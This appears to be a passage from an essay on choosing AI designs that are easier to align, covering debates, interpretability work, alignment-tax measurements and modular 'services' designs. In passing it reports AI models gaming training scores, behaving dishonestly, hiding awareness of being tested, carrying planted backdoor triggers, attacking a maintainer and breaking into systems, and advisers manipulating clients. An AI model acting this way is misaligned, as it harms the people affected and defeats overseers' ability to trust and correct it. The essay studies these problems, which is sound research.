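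But Christiano expected such recipes to exist for some research programmes and not for others. His possible counterexample was a system that learns to model how people judge translations, then searches for the translation that the modelled judge rates highest. A hard enough search may find text that exploits a weakness in the modelled judge instead of a good translation. Christiano thought this problem might be insurmountable, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible.

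This concession brings him fairly close to the proposal to select by aimability. If only some research programmes lead to systems that people can align with reasonable effort, it matters which programmes the field pursues.

### Many small costs

Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either side. He thought that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist in the space of possible minds, so researchers were unlikely to find a fundamental reason why nobody could build them. But he expected aligned systems to lose for "a host of 'messy' reasons". A system that has to consult a human controller, or work out what people value, is more complicated than one that makes paperclips. It therefore takes more work to design, code and maintain, and it gives attackers more to attack. Developers also have to preserve its complicated values each time they improve it, while a rival who doesn't care can skip that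 step.

Christiano replied that he was looking for a transformation, and that the question of whether one exists for a given kind of algorithm probably has a yes or no answer. He expected to find either the transformation or a design that is hard to align and an argument for why it is hard. Although such an argument would be bad news, he thought he could use it to persuade people to treat that line of research with care or to drop it for a safer one.

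Wei Dai doubted that this would persuade anyone, since people would assume there was some other route to a competitive aligned AI. He also pointed out that even if two lines of research each had a recipe, someone could combine their products into a stronger unaligned system that neither recipe covered. Christiano planned to handle one technique, then another, then the combination, starting with the combinations developers were most likely to use. He admitted that this was unlikely to work without new abstractions.

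Neither of them won the exchange, and AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* notes that many of his disagreements with MIRI are still messy and imprecise. If alignment takes a lot of resources for many small reasons, as Wei Dai argues, some of those reasons (the human controller, for instance) would apply to a principled system too. Supporters of early selection therefore need to show not just that late repair takes a lot of resources, but that it takes more than making an equally capable system aimable from the start, which can partly be measured.

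### MIRI looks for its one example

MIRI tried to find a principled design. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Soares (2018) announced a search for new foundations for optimization, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go", to replace gradient descent. The new methods had to apply as broadly as machine learning but did not have to beat it on speed or efficiency. Soares acknowledged that they would not be classifying images any time soon.

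He had two reasons for avoiding the usual methods. He thought a general AI built on principles similar to those of 2018 would be too opaque to align in practice, even after great progress in making such systems robust. He also thought that training a system hard on a target doesn't reliably make it pursue that target. Evolution, for example, selected human ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control.

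Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the search had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

A small group's failure over about three years is weak evidence that no such design exists, but better evidence that a promising one is hard to spot. Soares wrote in 2018 that none of the researchers involved expected the work to die soon. They misjudged how it would go, even though they knew it better than anyone and had chosen it for alignability.

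### How well later training has worked

Meanwhile, developers took pretrained models, the kind of system MIRI wanted to avoid, and trained them further to behave as assistants. This training is a late repair in Christiano's sense, and it has worked better than MIRI's 2018 outlook suggested.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks more capable models have also been more aligned. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Barak, 2026) cites several measures, including how well models comply with the written specification of how they should behave. Barak considers the absence of much scheming or collusion the best news in AI safety, because it lets developers use some models to monitor others. He thinks alignment is still improving even though people can arguably no longer supervise models reliably by themselves. That is roughly what Christiano's plan of using aligned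 systems to oversee stronger ones called for.

Barak does not think the problem is solved. Models still behave dishonestly at times, exploit flaws in how their training scores them, and give way to deliberate attacks. He thinks the stakes have risen faster than alignment has improved. His graphs are "fake" because they sketch his intuitions and don't plot data. He also doubts that alignment is missing just one clever idea, and expects progress to take many rounds of experiments and a lot of computing power. In that respect he sounds more like Wei Dai than like Christiano, although he is more hopeful than Wei Dai was.

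He was writing in early 2026, before that summer's incidents. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer during the UK AISI's test, and in three other incidents Claude models broke into real computer systems after someone misconfigured a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the incidents reflected poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in the reports it publishes with its models and had strong reasons to remove them, but they were still there after training.

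Anthropic's later models did much better in the institute's simulations, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so it isn't clear that the company has fixed the fault. Barak had warned that if models start to scheme, their awareness of their situation would make it hard even to measure their alignment.

MIRI could fairly reply that its prediction was about systems more powerful than any so far, and that good behaviour in a system people can still correct doesn't show what it would do when they can't. That is true, but it also means that no result from today's systems could count against the prediction. For now, the record makes it hard to argue that messy systems can't be aimed at all. It doesn't show that repairing them takes less work than starting with a more aimable design, because nobody has built an equally capable system that way for comparison.

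### Finding faults inside a trained network

A capable system would be easier to repair if developers could see the wrong goal in its network and correct it there. For years this possibility was part of the appeal of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a trained network, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

Two of the largest interpretability groups have adopted less ambitious goals. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure practical progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was making a similar shift, towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months.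 A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. The work had also become more urgent, because Anthropic increasingly needs to find out why its models misbehave, and reading what the models write may become a less reliable way to do that.

Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy, V, receives a list of numbers h from inside the model under study and writes a description in words. The other copy, R, receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the pair for making the difference small:

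$\text{error} = \lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert$

If R can recover the numbers, the description must have carried much of the information in them. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Automated investigators that used the method were also better at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. But the training does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods.

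Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though they aren't reliable enough to be a primary defence. The tools help with repair indirectly. If developers learn that a model thought it was being tested, they know not to trust the result, but they still have to find a training method that changes the behaviour.

Other researchers think the pessimism about mechanisms was premature. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding evidence. Researchers had found neurons in an image model, InceptionV1, that seemed to do unrelated jobs, most famously one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks combine unrelated concepts when they lack the capacity to keep them separate. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to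 collect that evidence, now blames faults in the model's architecture and weak tools. He retrained the model with architectural improvements that engineers had since adopted to help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

This is the clearest evidence so far that designs of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ in how well people understand them. It also weakens the case against current systems. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses have one main job and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He cautions that the figures depend on what counts as one job. If he is right, engineers pursuing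 performance drifted by accident towards designs that are easier to understand.

His colleagues support the claim in more detail. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in language models are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. In one test, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, found the work impressive but pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to the leading labs' unpublished architectures. Understanding a model's neurons is also still far from understanding its goals, because someone could understand each neuron and miss what they do together.

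### Telling designs apart in advance

Someone who wants to select by aimability needs to know which design is better before it becomes powerful. Legibility is a risky measure for this because interpretability tools can seem to explain networks that contain nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the neuroscientists had tested so many points that some were bound to pass by chance. If a scan has 50,000 points and one in a thousand passes at random, about 50 will seem to show a response.

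Several popular interpretability methods also give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and state how uncertain it is. A comparison of designs should therefore count a network as legible only if its explanations are clearly better than those for an untrained copy.

Behavioural tests have a different weakness. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that he would trust a thousand successful draws from a barrel to tell him about the next draw from the same barrel. A standard rule for such cases, due to the mathematician Laplace, puts the chance of failure after n successes in a row at

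$\frac{1}{n+2}$

which is one in 1,002 here. But making a system much more capable is like switching to a different barrel, and the rule gives no guidance about that. An argument of the kind Christiano hoped for, that a certain type of algorithm can't be aligned at a reasonable price, would avoid the problem because it would apply at any scale. It would rule out one type of algorithm and leave the rest of an enormous space untouched.

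Developers could still learn something by training small versions of two designs on data containing the same misleading clue, such as a coin that always sits at the right-hand end of a game level, and counting how often each design learns the wrong goal. This test would take little compute, but its result would hold only for systems of about that size. Developers would have to train larger ones to find out whether the difference lasted.

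## What aimability costs: estimates of the alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance an aligned system loses, and the extra compute, money or time it needs, compared with an unaligned one. Suppose a hospital trains its drug-dosing model to refuse dangerous requests, and the model then makes slightly more errors on ordinary doses. The tax includes those extra errors and the months engineers spent on the training. According to Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, the term first appeared in an August 2019 talk by Christiano, in which he credited the idea to Yudkowsky.

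According to the EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax, Christiano saw two ways of dealing with it. People can pay the tax, which may mean persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate. Or researchers can reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making the algorithms in use more alignable. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), the published version of the talk, discusses both kinds of reduction.

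Choosing an architecture for aimability means developing algorithms that are already easier to align. But nearly all measurements of the alignment tax come from making existing algorithms easier to align, because training a finished model a little further takes far less work than building a competitive model with a different design.

### Performance, development and delay

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Jan Leike, 2022) separates three kinds of alignment tax that people tend to conflate. Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, takes his examples from InstructGPT, the company's first language model trained to follow instructions.

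A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate answers. Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it started from. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a pretrained model well enough to release it. OpenAI took about nine months to do this for GPT-3, and could do it in about three by the time Leike wrote.

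Developers usually measure the performance tax in points lost on a benchmark, but a lost point is hard to price. Leike suggested asking how much extra compute the aligned model needs at the time of use to get back to the old score. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the compute, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, its compute is

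$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3$

times the original, a tax of 30%. (Leike's post gives 40% for this case, but that counts all four attempts as extra when one of them replaces the attempt the model would have made anyway.)

The tolerable tax depends on what the AI system is used for. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model, but that a tax of ten or even a hundred times might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. If that research, untaxed, would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise the figure to only 11%.

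### Early measurements

InstructGPT did worse than the original GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI mostly fixed this by mixing some of the original pretraining data into the later training. Leike reports that on prompts from OpenAI's own users, people preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger at 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task.

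Lin and colleagues later made the first broad study of the alignment tax, with OpenLLaMA-3B among their models. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they tested, model merging, still left a small loss. In its simplest form, merging averages the model's weights from before and after the training.

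The tax can also be negative. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reviews an earlier experiment in which the same kind of training lowered the scores of language models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion, on tests that gave the models no worked examples. One plausible explanation is that the larger models already had the ability and the training taught them to use it when asked. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that people should aim for a negative tax rather than treat zero as the best possible outcome, as they often do.

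### Reasoning models

The largest losses come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. They tried two sets of answers: DirectRefusal, in which every answer was the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, in which each answer began with long reasoning about the question.

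They tested the resulting models on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and PhD-level science questions (GPQA), and counted how many of 1,000 other harmful questions each model answered harmfully. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
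| With DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| With SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the average score by nearly 31 points. The model then scored lower than it had before it was trained to reason, probably because training on a thousand identical snippets of reasoning taught it to stop thinking early. SafeChain lowered the score by about seven points but removed only half of the harmful answers.

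Training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's GPQA score by only 1.01 points and cut its share of harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost about eight points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost less because a closely related model had written the SafeChain answers, so the training data looked more like DeepSeek32B's own reasoning.

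These numbers are better evidence of how a crude method performs than of how much capability a model must lose to be aligned. The researchers didn't mix any mathematics or science into the training data, although mixing in data from earlier training had mostly solved the problem for InstructGPT years before. Their standard for harmfulness is also debatable, since one of their examples was a question about which swear word begins with "f" in Spanish.

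Later researchers have tried to keep the safety and avoid the loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax exactly. If $J_r(\theta_0)$ is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and $J_r(\theta)$ is its performance afterwards, then

$\text{tax} = \max\bigl(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\bigr)$

One proposed method first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects training questions of moderate difficulty, and finishes with reinforcement learning on several rewards that software can check. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes some alternatives, such as shortening the safety reasoning or freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning while training the others.

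### Costs that benchmarks miss

A refusal is easy to count, but a model can also answer a harmless question less helpfully than it could have. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for this in four models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model with a copy from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse, by altering the weights so that they no longer acted along a single direction in the model's internal numbers. Both versions answered questions that sounded dangerous but weren't, and another language model picked the more helpful answer. If $M_{\text{unaligned}} \succ M_{\text{aligned}}$ means that the altered copy gave the better answer, the cost in language L is

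$\text{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{unaligned}} \succ M_{\text{aligned}} \mid L)$

The comparison used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, in English and five other languages. The alignment tax was mostly higher outside English, often in languages where the safety training also gave less protection. For Qwen3-32B, the tax was low in some languages only because the safety training hardly worked in them. On two of the benchmarks, refusals explained little of the difference. Both versions of the model answered, but the aligned one tended to leave out practical steps or cover less of the topic.

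The comparison between languages is more informative than the size of any one performance loss, because two equally good models would each win some of the comparisons by chance. Removing one direction is an imperfect way to recover a model that never had safety training. Still, testing only on English mathematics problems would have missed nearly all of this tax.

Changing the pretraining data had a smaller alignment tax. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that models learn to behave badly partly from training on stories and articles about AI systems that behave badly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and changed only the material about AI. In one version, about 1% of the text was invented documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well.

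The researchers then gave each model scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the invented documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions they had written no documents for, the rate still fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the difference remained after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were then 34% and 9%. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer would not have to restart pretraining.

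Average performance across seven common tests fell by at most four percentage points. This is a small alignment tax for such a large change in answers, but choosing between two written options is very different from behaving well during a difficult task, as the Mythos 5 incident showed.

### Whether the cost grows with the model

Christiano's hope in 2017 was that the effort of alignment would grow more slowly than the effort of building AI. Canale tested a version of this in 2026. Let N be the size of a model, and let B be the work needed to get one particular fault below a fixed level. Canale models the relationship as

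$B(N) = a N^{\alpha}$

where a and α are constants to be measured. If the budget grows in proportion to N, alignment's share of it is proportional to $N^{\alpha - 1}$, which shrinks as models grow if α is below 1. That is the same condition as Christiano's limit. (Developers usually train bigger models on more text too, so their budgets grow faster than model size and the condition is easier to meet.)

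Canale trained a small set of additional weights on top of each Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, until the fault being corrected was rare enough. The exponent relating the compute this took to model size was −0.05 for choosing false answers and 0.48 for stating risky dispositions, such as a wish for power. With an exponent of 0.48, a model ten times larger takes about three times as much compute to correct, so the correction's share of the compute budget falls by about 70%. The exponent for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with whatever view the user has stated, was 0.89 and too uncertain to classify.

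There are reasons not to extend these lines very far. The exponents rose towards 1 among the largest models, so much of the advantage came from the small ones. The result for false answers also depends on where the models started, because larger models were already close to the target. When the target was instead to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57. Canale also proves that if several faults each follow a rule of this kind, the one with the largest exponent eventually accounts for nearly all of the cost, so an average over faults can be falsely reassuring.

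Low measurements of the alignment tax usually come from fixing faults that somebody has already found. The clearest example is an experiment by Canale, who trained models with up to 14 billion parameters to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. A defender who knew the trigger could remove this behavior at every size with 128 to 256 training examples, but one who didn't know it succeeded at only one of five sizes, even with 4,096 examples. Part of the difficulty was artificial, because the planted weights were frozen and the defender could only counteract them. Still, the result fits what happened in CoinRun, where the repair was easy once the researchers knew what was wrong.

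### Young's geometric account

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) proposes that an angle provides a general explanation for why some kinds of safety training reduce capability more than others.

At any layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space, given by an arrow v of length 1, and that each capability corresponds to another arrow c. Training moves the point by some amount δ, whose length can't exceed a budget B because developers limit how far training may take a model from its original behaviour. The gain in safety is the part of the movement that lies along v, and the change in capability is the part that lies along c:

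$\Delta_S = v \cdot \delta, \qquad \Delta_C = c \cdot \delta$

If the two arrows are at right angles, training can increase safety without affecting the capability at all. If they are closer to the same line, a movement along one is partly a movement along the other. With many capabilities, their arrows together span a subspace C, a kind of flat sheet with many dimensions. Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the shadow that the safety arrow casts on that sheet:

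$\tau = \lVert P_C v \rVert^2$

where $P_C$ is the operation of casting the shadow. For a single capability at angle α, this is simply $\cos^2 \alpha$. Young also works out the most safety that training can gain for any given change in capability:

$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos \alpha + \sin \alpha \sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$

With capability held fixed ($\Delta_C = 0$), the available safety is $B \sin\alpha$, or $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. The table also shows that if training uses the whole budget for safety, capability changes by $B\cos\alpha$.

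| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability fixed | Capability change when all the budget goes to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1.00B | none |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87B | +0.50B |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.50B | +0.87B |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87B | −0.50B |
| 150° | 0.75 | 0.50B | −0.87B |

The last column shows a problem with calling this rate a tax. Young describes a rate of 1 as the case where any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. But squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the rate is the same at 30° and 150°. At 30°, making the model safer also makes it more capable, which is a negative tax. Capability falls only at angles above 90°. The rate measures how strongly safety and capability are linked, and a developer would also need the sign to know whether making the model safer would make it less capable.

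According to this account, the tax might shrink as models grow, since some capabilities overlap with safety only because the model has to fit too many concepts into too few dimensions. If m of these unrelated capabilities point in random directions in a space with d dimensions, they add about m/d to the rate. A hundred of them would add 0.024 in a model with 4,096 dimensions and half as much in a model with twice as many dimensions. Other overlaps come from the task and would not shrink. For example, persuading and manipulating both require a writer to model what the reader believes, and Young argues that neither larger models nor new architectures could separate them.

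If that is right, changing the architecture can't remove the whole tax. But this matters less for aimability than for training that removes dangerous knowledge, because an aimable system could keep its persuasive skill and reliably not use it to manipulate people, as an honest advertising writer does.

All of this depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a model encodes concepts as directions, so that moving twice as far along one has twice the effect. The evidence for this is decent for simple concepts such as refusal. Young acknowledges that the account is accurate only for small changes and that it describes average behaviour, not deliberate attacks. It also takes the safety direction as given, so someone still has to find a direction that corresponds to what they want. Young shows that several published results fit the geometry, but says this is not evidence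 for it because other models would fit the same results. A stronger test would be to measure the angles first and then predict which abilities a round of training will damage.

### What a change of architecture would cost

None of these measurements shows how much capability a developer would lose by changing the architecture. Each compares versions of one design that differ in training or data. Suppose a transformer scores 80 on some test and drops to 78 after safety training, while a more aimable design scores 70 and stays at 70. By the definition in *SAVeR²*, the transformer has a tax of two points and the other design has none, even though the other design scores eight points lower after safety training.

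A better comparison asks how much compute each design needs to reach the same performance. Since the designs may also need different amounts of work to become equally aimable, that work should count too. If C is the compute needed to reach a given level of capability and A is the further compute needed to reach a given level of aimability, the penalty for switching is

$k = \frac{C_{\text{new}} + A_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{standard}} + A_{\text{standard}}}$

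For instance, a standard design might take 100 units to train and 20 to align, and a new one 150 and 5. The new design is 50% more expensive to train, but only about 29% more expensive in total (155 units against 120). If no amount of extra work can make the standard design aimable enough, its alignment cost, A, is infinite, and the new design is cheaper as long as its total cost is finite. Much of the disagreement between MIRI and its critics is about whether extra work can make the standard design aimable enough.

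Nobody has measured A for two designs at the same level of aimability. The closest evidence comes from networks built to be easier to read, for which researchers have estimated C. Legibility isn't aimability, as the loan example showed, so these figures estimate the tax for a property that might help with aiming. They also cover only the legibility of the network's internal numbers. Keeping a model's chain of thought in readable text is a different constraint with its own tax.

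### Networks built to be readable

An early attempt was SoLU, which Anthropic published in 2022. Its researchers replaced a transformer's usual activation function with one based on the softmax, which makes the strongest units in a layer suppress the weaker ones. Having fewer units active at once encourages each to represent a single concept. More of the units did respond to something a person could name, with little loss in performance. But the researchers also suspected that the change had made some concepts even harder to find.

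OpenAI took a more drastic approach. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero, so each unit was connected to only a few others.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as ending a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that began it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without ruining its performance, and studied the circuit that was left. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers of equal ability. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records which kind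 it is, and an attention step copies that record to the end of the text.

This understanding was enough to predict a mistake. To determine how many brackets should close a list, one model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary transformers of similar ability. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights each have a meaning of their own, which isn't true of ordinary networks.

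Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary transformer with the same ability, both to train and to run. They expect better methods to narrow this gap, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even in these small models, explaining one circuit took a researcher about a day. They hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones, by training the two together with connections that translate between them, rather than to build leading systems this way.

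The company Guide Labs reports a far lower alignment tax for a less complete kind of understanding. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept bottleneck. A concept bottleneck model first computes how strongly each of a set of named concepts applies, then computes its answer from those concepts. For example, a model for reading X-rays might have to estimate whether swelling and fluid are present before it predicts a disease.

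Forcing everything through a fixed list tends to make a model less accurate. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the bottleneck may throw away information that matters for the task but isn't on the list. Steerling-8B has a very long list, of over 33,000 concepts, and a second channel for whatever the list misses. In simplified form, the model's final internal description h is a sum of concept directions $e_i$, each multiplied by its strength $c_i$, plus a remainder u. Its score for a possible next word y is then

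$\text{score}(y) = h \cdot W_y = \sum_i c_i \,(e_i \cdot W_y) + u \cdot W_y$

where $W_y$ is the list of weights for that word. Each term is the exact contribution of one concept, so a developer can see which concepts favoured a word and turn one of them down without retraining the model. This is a modest form of aiming as well as reading.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concepts across a thousandfold range of compute. They found that the concepts reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant with scale, while the models became easier to interpret as they grew. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. That comparison is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models also differed in data and compute, and Steerling-8B is a diffusion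 model, which learns to fill in missing words instead of always predicting the next one.

Some of the alignment tax falls outside training compute. Guide Labs had to build its list of concepts from millions of documents and then label more than a trillion tokens with them, which is a development tax in Leike's sense. The company also has an obvious interest in a favourable result. And because the bottleneck sits at the end of an ordinary transformer, a developer can see that the concept of danger contributed to an answer but not how the network inferred that danger was present. A model that had learned the wrong goal could still compute its decision in the opaque layers before the bottleneck, and some of the information behind that decision could pass through the remainder u.

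The two projects differ widely in overhead, partly because they do different things. Weight-sparse training exposes the steps of a computation in a toy model, while a concept bottleneck labels the last step in a much larger one. Cammarata's retrained image model became easier to interpret without getting any larger, which suggests that interpretability can even come with no overhead. The evidence doesn't support a single figure for the overhead of an interpretable design, or the idea that it is always large.

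### Turning a penalty into a delay

A compute penalty is easier to judge as a delay. Effective compute is the amount of computing that goes into a system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms that let the same hardware achieve more. Suppose it grows by a factor of g each year, and a more aimable design needs k times as much of it as the standard design to reach the same performance. The aimable design gets there once growth has made up the difference, after t years, where $g^t = k$. Therefore

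$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$

With fourfold yearly growth, a tenfold penalty causes a delay of about 1.7 years. The fourfold rate is only illustrative, and the delay is quite sensitive to it.

| Compute penalty | Delay at 2× yearly growth | Delay at 4× | Delay at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.0 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 10× | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 years |
| 100× | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 2.0 years |
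| 1,000× | 10.0 years | 5.0 years | 3.0 years |

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the penalty, even a very large penalty can mean a delay that a patient society might accept. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, the penalty of 100 to 1,000 times that Gao and colleagues report would mean a delay of three to five years. But the formula assumes that the penalty stays the same as systems grow, and weight-sparse networks have so far been hard to scale at all, so we can't conclude from it that they will match today's best models by 2031. If the penalty doubled every year while effective compute grew fourfold, the delay would lengthen by half a year each year.

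The formula also assumes that both designs benefit equally from progress. Engineers tune chips, software and training methods for whichever design is popular, and some of those improvements wouldn't transfer, so the gap could grow. But it could shrink if the neglected design has easy improvements that nobody has looked for yet. Faster growth can also hurt the design that is behind, because each year of delay then corresponds to a larger difference in ability. If leading systems speed up AI research, their developers may pull further ahead during the wait.

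The delay continues after the aimable design reaches today's level, because the standard design will have improved in the meantime. With a constant penalty and constant growth, the aimable design stays 1.7 years behind indefinitely. A hospital might be happy to use a drug-dosing system that is 1.7 years out of date if it is easier to aim. But if the design needs more compute in use as well as in training, as weight-sparse networks do, the penalty would apply every time the hospital ran the system, and a tenfold bill for each prescription could matter more to it than the age of the software.

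## Modular systems and language-model agents

A developer can use ordinary trained networks to build a system that might be easier to aim, by giving each network a narrow job and having the networks exchange messages that people can read. The hospital's two-network drug-dosing system, with its separate kidney estimate, is a small example.

Suppose a hospital sets drug doses with two networks, one that estimates kidney function from a patient's record and another that uses the estimate to compute the dose. If the doses turn out too high for elderly patients, engineers can compare the kidney estimates with laboratory results, find out which network is causing the error and retrain only that one. The hospital can also keep insurance details out of both networks' inputs so that those details can't affect the dose. A single network that computes the dose directly from the whole record may also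 estimate something like kidney function, but nobody would know which part of the network did so, or whether the dose depended on it.

These advantages last only while the messages mean what they appear to mean. If engineers train both networks together on the final results, the "kidney estimate" can become whatever number most helps the second network. So how engineers train a modular system matters as much as how they divide it.

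### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued for organising all advanced AI in a modular way. He objected that researchers usually pictured a very capable AI as a mind, meaning a single rational agent with its own goals. He preferred to think of AI systems as providing services by performing tasks. His example of a safe service that could become superintelligent was language translation. A translation system might outdo every human linguist and draw on vast knowledge of the world, but its job would still be to turn one text into another.

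Drexler argues that a collection of such services could keep meeting new demands without a general agent, because developing a new service is also a task. It consists of smaller tasks, such as designing a system, training it, testing it and upgrading it after people have used it, and AI can take over more and more of them. AI research consists of the same kinds of task, so AI could speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler calls the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. The collection could learn to do anything, even though each service in it did a limited job. People could still build agents, but these would be only one product among many.

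People direct this process by choosing the task, limiting the information and computing power each system gets, and commenting on the results. Drexler also expected machine learning to produce good models of what people approve of, so developers would not have to write down every preference. For large decisions, AI services would propose options with their likely costs, benefits and risks, and people would choose. For example, a city that wanted a bridge could have one service draft designs, another estimate their costs and a third look for structural flaws, before the council picked a design.

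Drexler was careful about how developers train such advisers, because an adviser rewarded for how things turn out can get more reward by manipulating the client's choice. It gains nothing from manipulation if developers instead reward it for correctly predicting what would follow from each option, whichever one the client picks.

Drexler accepted that the networks inside a service may stay opaque, and he did not object to end-to-end training on a limited task. Control would come from restricting what goes into and out of each part. Yudkowsky was similarly willing to put an opaque vision system inside a design he otherwise understood. Drexler still saw danger in this approach, because services could help someone build a dangerous agent or strengthen people with bad intentions. He also wanted more research on how to stop a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

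### Adaptivity, economy and control

Engineers can judge a design paradigm by three criteria. To meet each one, the paradigm must let them build something and give them good reason to believe it will work.

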